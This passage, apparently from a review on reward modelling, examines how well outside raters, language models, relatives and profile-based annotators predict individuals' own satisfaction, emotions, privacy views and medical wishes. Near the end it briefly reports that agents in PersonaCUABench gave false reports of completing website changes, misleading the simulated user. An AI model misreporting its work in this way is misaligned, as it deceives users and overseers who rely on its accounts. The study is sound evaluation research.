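Relevance is at least partly a matter of fact, since a page either gives the year an opera house was completed or doesn't, but satisfaction depends more on the person. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compared users' satisfaction with outsiders' estimates of it. Fifty-one people at a Chinese university asked questions they wanted answered, and another 25 played the part of an AI system, using search engines to find the answers. After each conversation, the user rated every reply and then the conversation as a whole, from 0 to 4. The researchers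 later had three outsiders read the conversation and rate it in the same way, putting themselves in the user's place as far as possible.

The table shows how often the middle of the three outsiders' ratings matched the user's own.

| Scale | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All five grades | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| Two highest grades merged | 68.3% | 61.6% |

On the full scale, outsiders were wrong about most conversations, by an average of 0.93 grades. Merging "satisfied" with "highly satisfied" nearly doubled the rate of agreement. Chu and colleagues explain that people have different ideas of what deserves the top grade. An outsider might mark down a good answer because it is long or has no pictures, while another reader would not mind.

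The increase is partly automatic, because two people who choose between the top two grades by tossing coins will match half the time before the grades are merged and every time afterward. Chu and colleagues do not adjust the users' agreement with outsiders for chance, so it is hard to say how much of the 61.6% reflects insight into the user. The coarser scale is suitable only for developers who don't need to distinguish satisfied users from delighted ones.

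Outsiders matched users slightly more often on single replies than on whole conversations. Chu and colleagues suggest that this is because whole conversations are more complicated to judge. Chance could also explain the gap, because the published percentages correspond to only 159 conversations and 682 replies.

### Outsiders who learned to agree with one another

At first the outsiders hardly agreed among themselves. Fleiss' kappa for whole conversations was −0.13 on the full scale and 0.12 with the top grades merged. Chu and colleagues then had them reconsider in stages, first after learning which items they had disagreed on, then after seeing one another's ratings, and finally after discussing, in their groups of three, the conversations they still disagreed on.

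Discussion greatly improved the raters' agreement with each other, bringing kappa on the full scale to 0.96, but it barely changed their agreement with the users. That rose from 33.3% to 34.6% on the full scale and from 61.6% to 62.9% with the top grades merged, a gain of two conversations out of 159 in each case.

The outsiders' original disagreements were more informative. With the top grades merged, the user agreed with the outsiders on 91% of conversations where all three had independently given the same rating. Where the outsiders had split two to one, the user agreed with the majority on 68% and with the third on 22%. This information is lost after discussion, when nearly every conversation has a unanimous rating.

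The user and the outsiders differed by two grades or more on 33 conversations, and the user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Eight of these users said the replies were too short to be useful, and three said they were too long. Others objected to one-sided, out-of-date or aggressive replies, and two complained that the answers came too slowly, which is easy to overlook in a transcript. Eight gave no reason. Outsiders like these would probably miss a reward model's most serious mistakes, where it predicts that a user will be satisfied and the user is not.

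Developers often need to know only which of two outcomes a person preferred, and one test in this study comes close to that. Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations by the same user, one rated 3 or 4 overall and the other rated lower, and tried to identify the higher-rated one by comparing the average ratings of their replies. They succeeded 86% of the time using the user's own ratings of the replies, but only 65% using the outsiders', which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the users, who rated the replies and the whole conversation in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent.

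### Averaging several raters

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied how many outsiders it takes to get stable ratings. They recruited 124 crowd workers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers took the perspective of the person seeking a film and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, including accuracy, satisfaction, trust, rapport and humanness. After removing careless work, the researchers had 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per conversation.

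Their main measure of reliability compares two sources of variation. Write *D* for the variance due to real differences between conversations, as raters see them, and *N* for the variance due to the raters, which covers both random error and the fact that some people are stricter than others. The reliability of a single rating is *D* / (*D* + *N*). Averaging *k* ratings divides the noise by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

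*D* / (*D* + *N*/*k*)

A single satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30, so *N* was about 2.3 times *D*. Averaging across the typical number of raters in this study (*k* = 5.14) raised reliability to 0.69. A single humanness rating had a reliability of 0.12, so *N* was about 7.3 times *D*, and averaging raised reliability only to 0.41. By the same formula, humanness ratings would need about 16 raters per conversation to reach 0.69.

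Accuracy and satisfaction were both at 0.69 and usefulness was at 0.67, but rapport was only at 0.47. Müller and colleagues conclude that outsiders can judge practical qualities from a transcript better than social ones. The low reliability for humanness may also have a simpler explanation. Both people in every conversation were human, so the conversations may have differed little in how human the recommender seemed. *D* would then be small and reliability low even with careful raters. Ratings of a mix of people and clumsy chatbots might be much more reliable.

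The study's second measure of reliability was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which Müller and colleagues attribute to differences in strictness. But both measures treat these differences as noise, so they should have given similar results, as they did for the remaining quality, transparency. The zeros may come from a problem in fitting the statistical model. Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.28 for satisfaction, supports the higher figures from the first measure.

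### The halo effect

People often let their overall impression of something influence their ratings of its particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. A rater who likes how a conversation turned out may give the recommender high marks for trustworthiness, attentiveness and clarity without thinking about each one separately.

Müller and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 qualities fell into three groups whose ratings rose and fell together. The most closely correlated group contained satisfaction, trust, and the intention to use the system or buy what it recommended. Another contained control, adaptability and attentiveness, and the third contained six qualities related to competence, such as accuracy and ease of use. The three groups were also closely related to one another, so raters seemed to be reporting one general impression when they scored these 13 qualities. The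 other five qualities, which included humanness, rapport and novelty, were more independent.

A halo would be a serious problem for testing a reward model that predicts several separate judgements. If Ben's rating of attentiveness mostly reflects whether he liked the result, a model that predicts only general approval could score better against his ratings than one that predicts Ana's view of attentiveness well. Asking him 18 questions would also give the developers little more information than asking a few.

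However, correlated ratings do not prove a halo effect, because accurate recommendations can make people both more satisfied and more trusting. The seekers' own ratings might have been just as closely correlated. Low reliability could also make some qualities look more distinct than they are. If raters' errors on different qualities were unrelated, the correlation between average ratings of satisfaction and humanness could not exceed √(0.69 × 0.41), or about 0.53, even if the two qualities were perfectly correlated.

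Only the seekers could have settled this, and Müller and colleagues did not compare the workers' ratings with any from the seekers. The study therefore measures reliability but not validity. With a reliability of 0.69, the average rating could correlate with the seekers' own satisfaction at no more than √0.69, or about 0.83. But reliability sets no minimum for that correlation, because workers can agree with one another and still misjudge the seeker's satisfaction.

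## Substitutes inferring feelings, privacy concerns and medical wishes

A substitute has to infer how someone felt about something they wrote, how much of their private life they would let an AI system pass on, or which treatment they would refuse. An outsider who judges a search result can at least check whether the page answers the query, but no such check exists for these inferences.

### Emotions in social media posts

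Li and colleagues doubt third-party labels for private states and tested them on emotions. They had 123 participants in the United States upload 729 of their own social media posts from the previous year. Participants marked every emotion they thought each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27, or answered "neutral". Six paid outsiders then labelled each post from the same screenshot. Three shared the participant's age group, gender and racial group, and the other three differed from the participant on at least two of these. Five language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post. The researchers took a majority vote on each emotion within each group of raters.

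Precision is the share of a rater's labels that the author also gave. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the rater found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives macro averages. The researchers calculated each measure for each emotion and then averaged the results across emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

| Raters | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad categories |
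|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographically similar people | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Demographically dissimilar people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Someone who ticked emotions at random, as often as the authors did, would have an F1 below 0.1, so all three groups got some information from the posts. But the people's majority votes included less than a third of the emotions the authors had marked. Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of this. When the researchers merged the 28 categories into seven, F1 rose to about a half, partly because there were fewer ways to be wrong.

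Demographic similarity brought a small improvement, mostly in recall. Scored individually, similar annotators had an average F1 of 0.30 and dissimilar ones 0.28. The gap was much larger for the annotators' votes on the median post, where similar annotators had an F1 of 0.29 and dissimilar annotators had an F1 of 0, meaning their vote got no emotion right on at least half of the posts. However, many posts had only one or two emotions, so a single extra match could raise a post's F1 from 0 to a high value. Li and colleagues had too few posts from each demographic group to find out which shared trait helped. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference, and their median F1 stayed at 0.40. If Ben came from the same background as Ana, he would probably read her feelings slightly better than another stranger would, but he would still miss most of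 them.

### The emotions everyone missed

All the raters did badly on realisation, relief and "neutral". They did better on anger, love and sadness, and on posts that named the feeling or contained a phrase such as "thank you". One author introduced a pet dove by name and species and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, though the words expressed none of them. Other posts came from Reddit discussions, and the raters could not see what the author was replying to.

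The language models almost never labelled a post as expressing no emotion. Authors marked about 46 of the 729 posts "neutral", but only about one post received that label from a majority of the models. Some of the posts that authors marked neutral contained emotional language, so a reader could reasonably have expected the author to mark an emotion.

This tendency also helps explain the models' higher F1. The models had the same precision as the similar annotators and beat them only in recall. The averages imply, very roughly, that for every ten labels from the authors, the models' votes contained 13 and the similar annotators' votes about eight. The models also agreed with one another more often, so fewer of their labels would have dropped out in the vote. The human annotators might have scored higher if the researchers had counted every emotion marked by at least one of the three, although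 precision would have fallen.

The models scored better than human substitutes, but they are still not a valid standard. They missed half of the emotions the authors had marked, and most of the labels they gave were for emotions the authors had not marked. If developers used the models' labels to test an emotion predictor, they would reward it for finding feelings in posts whose authors reported none. Newer language models may label posts more accurately, but they cannot recover information the author left out.

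The post authors' labels may contain errors. Two researchers reviewed them, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 9.2% to be clear mismatches with the post. They kept these labels because an outsider cannot verify what an author felt. Even if all of these labels were mistakes, they would not explain such low scores. The annotators' task may have been easier than inferring a private feeling, because post authors marked what each post expressed. They were also rereading posts that could be months old, which put them in a position closer to the annotators'.

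### Ratings in the moment and ratings afterwards

The timing of a first-party label may affect how well outsiders match it. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used two collections of recordings, IEMOCAP and MuSE, in which both speakers and observers had rated the speakers' emotions. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and the speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings. MuSE contains unscripted monologues, and the speakers rated themselves as soon as they finished.

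The ratings cover valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). El-Tawil and colleagues measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical ratings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores or uses more of the scale.

In IEMOCAP, observers and speakers agreed well on valence (0.78) and fairly well on activation (0.56). In MuSE, agreement was 0.30 on valence and −0.04 on activation. Agreement may have been higher in IEMOCAP because speakers rated themselves from recordings, so they saw what observers saw. Acting may also have raised agreement, since actors try to make emotions visible. MuSE speakers also gave one rating to a whole monologue, while observers rated short segments, but averaging the observers' ratings over the monologue raised agreement on valence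 only to 0.35 and did not improve agreement on activation.

The same difference could arise with reward judgements. Ana might label an agent's behaviour while using the agent or later, while watching a clip. Ben would probably match her later labels better, but the earlier ones may be closer to what the developers want to know.

El-Tawil and colleagues then trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on both collections. On MuSE, an audio model predicted observers' ratings of activation moderately well (0.48) and the speakers' own ratings hardly at all (0.03). For valence, the best text model fell from 0.64 on observers' ratings to 0.31 on speakers' own. Developers who tested either model only against observers' ratings would have missed the drop. On IEMOCAP, the audio model reached 0.53 for self-reported activation, so the near-zero result may not apply to acted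 speech or to ratings that people give after watching themselves.

The models predicted valence much better when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-20B, to rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5. For samples rated 5, the same model's valence predictions scored 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. For samples rated 1 or 2, they scored close to 0 on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. The researchers suggest that people show their feelings more openly when talking about something important to them.

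If so, Ben might judge Ana's reactions fairly well when she cares about the behaviour, but poorly otherwise. However, the same language model scored the significance and made the best predictions, so it may have given high scores to the passages that were easiest for it to interpret. Significant events may also produce more extreme feelings, and the coefficient tends to be higher when ratings are widely spread. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this explanation is still possible because very good and very bad experiences would cancel out in that correlation.

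### Agreement about privacy

Ratings of an AI system's output are closer to reward judgements than emotion labels are. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings from 94 adults in the United States. GPT-5 wrote one response to each of 90 scenarios in which an assistant handles private information, for example to summarise a meeting or answer an email. Each participant rated the responses to five scenarios for helpfulness and privacy protection, so at least five people rated each response. Five language models, including GPT-5, answered the same questions five times each.

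Participants liked most of the responses but often disagreed about particular ones (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36). In 30% of scenarios, at least two people chose opposite ends of the scale when asked whether the response respected privacy norms. Two participants accepted a response that put a temporary password in an email, while the others considered it a violation.

The language models agreed much more. Alpha was 0.78 across the five models and between 0.88 and 0.98 across repeated runs of the same model. These figures alone do not show that the questions had clear answers or that the models answered them correctly. The table shows how well each model's ratings correlated with the participants' average rating of each scenario.

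| Judge | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mistral | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| All five combined | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Combining 25 ratings from five models gave no better results than using GPT-5 alone. Averaging could not remove the mistakes the models shared. In one scenario, a woman asked for job-hunting tips and the response described a friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed the mismatch, but all five models called the response helpful in every run. A model can also be consistent because it fails to distinguish between cases. Qwen-3 had the highest agreement between runs, but it chose "agree" for every scenario when asked whether the response respected the user's personal privacy preferences.

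Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are poor stand-ins for users. The evidence for this is stronger for some models and questions than for others, because the average of five people's ratings is noisy when they disagree. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.36, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.74, and even a perfect judge's correlation with that average would be expected to reach only √0.74, or 0.86. GPT-5's correlation of 0.68 on privacy is not very far below that. The low correlations for helpfulness may be partly due to a lack of variation in the participants' ratings, 87% of which described the response as helpful.

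For an individualised reward model, disagreement among participants matters more than the models' errors, because even a perfect prediction of the average would be wrong about many individuals. The study may not capture how strict people are about their own data, because participants rated scenarios from an existing collection rather than their own messages.

Some of the language models treated clients' first names as harmless when participants did not. Human raters would make the same mistake if their employer's guidelines required them to ignore first names.

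### Relatives predicting medical choices

All of these substitutes were strangers to the people they judged for, but medical researchers have studied substitutes who know the person well. When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient appointed or a close relative. In much of the United States, surrogates have to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. Like proxy raters, they have to judge what another person would prefer, but the stakes are far higher.

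The usual estimate of surrogates' accuracy comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies. In each study, patients read about hypothetical situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and said which treatments they would want. Surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. They were right about 68% of the time, across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law, and pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than others. In several studies doctors were less accurate than surrogates, so knowing the patient seems to help.

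A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found similar levels of agreement, ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71% and half of the results between 64% and 75%. Its evidence about discussion is more encouraging. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, though these pairs may also have been closer in other ways. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a member of the research team.

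All these patients answered hypothetical questions, and some would presumably have answered differently on another day, which limits how accurate any surrogate could be. Ana's labels for clips she has just watched should be a more reliable standard. She and Ben also wouldn't face the grief and pressure of a hospital, where surrogates may do worse than in these studies.

### Relatives compared with a general rule

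Most people want similar things in some situations, so an accuracy of 68% does not show how much surrogates know about the individual patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the reviewers Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler therefore compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the public. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise.

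In the same scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios suitable for this comparison were easier.) Many scenarios gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had to apply the rule according to whether the description sounded hopeful. Even so, surrogates who had known the patient for years were, on average, no more accurate than a rule based on what most people want.

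The rule and the relatives could be equally accurate on average but right about different patients. The rule is always wrong about patients with unusual wishes, and relatives might recognise some of them. A later study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, provides data to check this. In 200 patient-surrogate pairs, the patient chose between a clot-dissolving drug and an alternative, and the surrogate predicted the choice. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published counts. The third column shows the accuracy of predicting the more common choice for everyone.

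| Alternative to the drug | Surrogates right | Common choice right | Kappa | Patients with the less common choice whom surrogates predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 2 of 19 |
| A standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 9 of 43 |
| An adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 41 of 84 |

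Surrogates did worse than the constant guess every time, even when 96% of their predictions were correct. In the first three scenarios, they recognised only 12 of the 67 cases in which a patient made the less common choice, which is where an individual prediction would be most useful. Most people have probably never discussed stroke drugs or trial designs with their families, so surrogates may do better on subjects that come up in ordinary life.

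Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked about a wider range of wishes. They compared 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over with their partners on three medical treatments and 11 other aspects of the end of life, such as being free of pain or not dying alone. The share of exactly correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%.

The highest figure was for life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovering the capacity to make decisions. In this sample 94.6% of people would refuse it, so predicting refusal for everyone would have been more accurate than asking their partners. Even excluding the roughly one in ten partners who said they had no idea what the person wanted, the partners' answers were right only about 91% of the time.

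The other 11 questions used four grades of importance. Respondents matched their partner's exact grade on an average of 5.1 questions, and correctly judged whether their partner considered the item important or unimportant on 8.6. They got this simpler judgement wrong in only 7.5% of cases for living without pain, but in 41.8% for choosing where to die. People can guess that someone would rather avoid pain without knowing them, but preferences about where to die are more personal, and even partners can misjudge them.

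More than 80% of respondents nevertheless believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who answered "very well" did give 0.66 more exact answers out of 11 than those who said they knew little, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. The real gaps in knowledge may be larger than those measured, because some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together.

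### When surrogates give their own wishes

Surrogates may mispredict a patient's wishes because they attribute their own wishes to the patient (projection). Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked for projection among seriously ill patients and their surrogates. Of the surrogates' wrong predictions, 62.5% of the 144 about resuscitation and 88.4% of the 294 about whether to extend life or relieve pain matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient.

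Some of these matches would have happened by chance. With two equally popular options, a surrogate's wishes would match their prediction about half the time even if the two were unrelated. The first figure is therefore modest evidence of projection, and the second is much stronger evidence. A surrogate's prediction could also influence their wishes. For example, a surrogate who wrongly believes that her husband wants resuscitation may want it for him because of that belief.

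In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships considered a treatment that could restore health but could also leave the patient bedbound or unaware. They gave the minimum chance of success they would accept for themselves, the minimum they thought their partner would accept, and the minimum they would accept on their partner's behalf. Their predictions of their partner's answer differed from their own answers by an average of 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not question the partners, so they could not tell whether people were projecting their own wishes or were right to expect similar ones.

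Projection can be a sensible way to guess. Couples may share many values, and someone with no other information about their partner would usually guess better from their own wishes than by tossing a coin. But if Ben always predicted that Ana would share his opinion, he would be wrong on every clip where they differed.

Batteux and colleagues also found that surrogates accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success 4.8 points lower than they predicted their partner would require. Surrogates who had discussed such situations with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, and those who felt this were more confident in their decisions. But none of these three factors was associated with choosing what they predicted their partner would choose.

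Surrogates may not follow their own predictions of what a patient would want, because they want to protect the patient or cannot bear to lose them. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, participants believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences. It also cites a review in which family members predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement. Developers who recruit Ana's sister should therefore ask her what Ana would choose, rather than ask her to choose for Ana.

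Hospitals can have good reasons to rely on relatives who predict no better than a general rule. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, asking their views on using algorithms to predict patients' wishes. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should still control how decisions are made. The other five would not use such a prediction because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. These reasons concern who has the right to decide, so they don't apply when developers only want to know whether a model predicts Ana's judgements. Her sister is then worth recruiting only if she predicts Ana's labels better than a guess based on what most people would say.

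## Raters who judge on behalf of a described user

Raters who evaluate personalised AI systems often have only a description of the user, such as a profile, a list of requirements or a record of past conversations, whereas relatives who predict a patient's wishes have usually known the patient for years. The raters judge the system's output on the user's behalf, much as the crowd workers in the study by Müller and colleagues judged conversations for people looking for a film.

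In four evaluations from 2026, raters judge on behalf of a described user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma and colleagues) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Zhang and colleagues study how language models gather facts about users from old conversations and apply them in new answers. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues) examines "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge it informally. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues) tests AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser for different kinds of people.

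| Study | Human raters | What they saw | What they judged | The users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Five, who divided 2,830 pairs of answers between them, plus a final checker | The question, its context and the user's requirements | How well each answer met the requirements, from 1 to 5 | 2,830 people who had asked questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three | Users' conversations, then lists of facts about them | Whether each fact was plausible, whether it should affect an answer, and which of two answers was better given that fact | 47 real people and 30 synthetic users |
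| Itzhak and colleagues | Six | A description of the user, a programming problem and two answers | Which answer suited the user better | Two invented programmers |
| Li and colleagues | Two | The user's messages and profile, the agent's final answer and a list of open tabs | How satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 5 | Personas played by a language model |

None of these researchers report asking a real user to check the answers, and in the last two studies there was nobody to ask.

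### Following a description and predicting a person

Suppose Ana is unavailable, but the developers have a profile of her that a language model wrote from her comments on a few clips. It reads: "Ana thinks an agent is respectful if it stays out of other agents' orchards." Ben labels fifty clips by this rule and never misapplies it. When Ana returns and labels the same clips, she agrees with him on 38.

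In eight of the other clips, the agent stayed in its own orchard but threw rubbish over the boundary. Ana calls this disrespectful, but it did not happen in any of the clips she had commented on, so the profile is incomplete. In the remaining four, the agent entered a neighbour's orchard only to clear up rubbish, which Ana considers respectful. She would not endorse the profile if she read it, because she objects to agents taking other agents' apples, not to agents entering other orchards.

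Ben followed the profile with 100% accuracy but predicted Ana's judgements with 76% accuracy. Taking more care would not have helped him, and a second rater who applied the profile equally well would have made the same twelve mistakes.

Ana might also reject a profile that predicts her labels well. For instance, she could deny favouring agents of a certain colour but label clips as if she did. A model of her reward judgements should then match her labels, although developers might want to ask whether she stands by them.

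Dong and colleagues gave human judges only a description of a person and compared their answers with that person's own. The judges were often wrong. This is more direct evidence about predicting people than the four newer studies offer, because the judges' answers were checked against a real person's.

### How well raters follow a description

Raters can easily follow a description when it amounts to a clear list. Ma and colleagues took their users' requirements from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions in which each user also explains what they want to know. According to *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026), the requirements are key points extracted from that explanation, so they are based on the user's own words.

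For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the requirements and another that deliberately avoided them. Annotators rated how well each answer met the requirements, and the average scores by subject area were between 4.84 and 4.93 out of 5 for the answers written to meet them and between 1.44 and 1.49 for the others. Gemini-3-Flash picked the answer written to meet the requirements in 72–76% of pairs when it wasn't given the requirements and in 98–99% when it was. Another language model that was given the requirements agreed with the annotators on the better answer in 97.5% of pairs.

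Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's distinctions are clear and that reward models fail because they cannot infer what the user wants. The first conclusion is well supported. But the same list guided the writing of the answers, the annotators' scores and the choice of correct answer, so near-perfect agreement was likely whether or not the list captured what the user cared about. Users also wrote their explanations before seeing either answer, and someone might prefer an answer that makes a useful point they had not thought to request, or dislike one that covers every requirement at length.

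The annotators' scores are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The annotators divided the pairs between them, so we cannot tell whether a second person would have agreed. The researchers also revised 156 pairs that annotators had criticised, so the final scores partly reflect editing. The intended answers also averaged 4.89 or more for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.30 to 4.72 for the others, so a rater who ignored the user would still have had some reason to choose them.

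Raters find it harder to follow a description when they have to work out what it implies. Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to compare answers to programming problems for a beginner, who wants clear explanations, and for an advanced developer, who wants concise, technical answers. Each student judged 12 comparisons and chose an overall winner or a tie. Pairs of students agreed 94% of the time (kappa 0.80) on problems in their original wording, but 40% of the time (kappa −0.17) on problems rewritten to include the user's own requests.

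The fall is based on only eight rewritten problems, and Itzhak and colleagues consider it inconclusive. The 94% may also be higher than usual, because they excluded very long answers and comparisons on which language-model judges disagreed too much. Their interviews are more informative. Students found the work exhausting and sometimes skimmed the longer answers. They also had trouble judging whether an answer met technical requests that they didn't share or fully understand, such as a particular analysis of a program's efficiency. Raters who sincerely try to take a user's perspective may still judge poorly if they lack that user's expertise.

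Reading any profile, even the wrong one, may also change a verdict. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator without access to the user's profile preferred the answer written without that profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator was given the true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this shift, so the other 43% did not depend on having the right profile. If Ben reacted the same way, nearly half of the change in his judgements would have little to do with Ana.

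### How descriptions go wrong

Zhang and colleagues show how easily a profile can misrepresent someone. They used a language model to extract facts about users from their conversations with chatbots. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection. Annotators judged whether each fact made sense given the conversation, and flagged 1,225 of the 1,983 as uncertain or wrong.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the reasons. In 54% of cases, the extracting model had generalised too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16%, it had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model added "five years of marketing experience" to the user's profile. Ben might follow such a profile faithfully and prefer an answer full of marketing jargon that the user would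 not understand.

Annotators can remove many of these mistakes, but they can only judge whether a fact is plausible. The person who asked for a translation may in fact be learning French, and a well-supported fact may no longer be true. In a small trial on 250 facts, an automatic check followed by revision raised the share of facts that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. This probably made the profiles more cautious, but nobody asked the users whether the profiles were more accurate.

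Motives are particularly hard to infer from a record of behaviour. For *SimInter* (2026), three graduate students checked 105 claims in the profiles of 45 users of a recommendation system. When the claims were about which aspects users liked, 75% of the students' judgements were that the evidence fully supported them. When the claims were about why users watched what they did, the figure was 27.5%, and the remaining judgements were that the evidence partly supported them. A rater who knows what Ana chose but not why will struggle to judge on her behalf when her reasons would lead her away from her usual choices.

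Researchers who invent a user avoid factual errors about a real person, but the invented user can be a stereotype. Itzhak and colleagues compared their invented advanced developer with a profile based on an actual YouTube channel about advanced programming. Language-model judges preferred GPT-5.1's answers to those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, 91% of the time for the invented developer but only 28% of the time for the YouTube profile. The researchers suggest that this is because the profile also included a preference for simple, tutorial-style explanations. The comparison using the YouTube profile covered only 25 problems. The person behind the channel took no part, so even this more realistic profile may be wrong.

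### Outsiders who agree and miss the need

In *PersonaCUABench*, a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, plays the described user, who is one of 44 personas. The model receives a profile and a hidden instruction containing everything the user wants, then writes a request in that person's words. The agent sees only the request and the answers to any questions it asks. At the end, the model rates the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5.

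Two human annotators rated 990 results on the same scale. They could see the profile and the conversation but not the hidden instruction. For one fifth of the results, there was no profile and the request was the original instruction. The researchers also used a separate run of GPT-5.6-terra as an external judge. The table shows how often each annotator gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user and as the external judge. The kappas in brackets give partial credit for near misses.

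| Compared with | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 37.5% (0.37) | 37.3% (0.44) |
| External judge | 48.6% (0.52) | 58.2% (0.60) |

The annotators agreed less with the simulated user than with the external judge. They had not seen the hidden instruction, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the judge had seen it. Li and colleagues suggest that the annotators and the judge agreed more because both rated the outcome from outside the conversation. The researchers had told the judge to consider what the user had said and who the user was, while the simulated user treated the instruction as its own goal. Agreement may therefore depend as much on the question raters answer as on the information they have.

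The simulated user's ratings also tracked success better than the external judge's. On information-finding tasks, their correlation with the share of requirements the agent met was 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the external judge's ratings. This is some evidence that agreement among outsiders is a poor guide to whether the agent met the user's need. However, success here means carrying out the hidden instruction, which isn't always what the user asked for. In 138 cases, the automatic check counted it as a failure when an agent correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review the result.

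Proxy raters who see the same evidence can agree and still be wrong, because they all lack the same information. The researchers examined 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse on a persona's request than on the original instruction. In 17% of them, the only requirements the agent stopped meeting were ones the user had never mentioned. Two careful raters who saw only the conversation could both give such a result 5 out of 5.

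An agent's false report can mislead the user in the same way as any other reader. Of the 800 tasks in which an agent failed to make the right change to a website for a persona, the simulated user initially judged 56% to be complete. After seeing what had changed on the site, it judged only 27% to be complete. First-party labels are therefore a better standard if users have seen the outcome as well as the agent's report.

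A language model's ratings cannot show how well human annotators predict people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated satisfaction ratings are no substitute for feedback from real users. In this study, the same language model played both the simulated user and the external judge, so the difference between them comes from their roles and instructions, not from two people's tastes.

Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed less with one another. When they compared a personalised answer with a generic one, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.325. Even a perfect predictor of their shared view would therefore be expected to correlate at only about 0.77 with their average rating. The best language-model judge reached 0.376. The annotators rated 54.6% of personalised answers as no better than the generic ones, which is evidence that personalisation can look unhelpful to outsiders.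 But the researchers had paired users with questions from another collection that those users had not asked, so there were no user judgements to check the annotators' ratings against.

### Why researchers use described users

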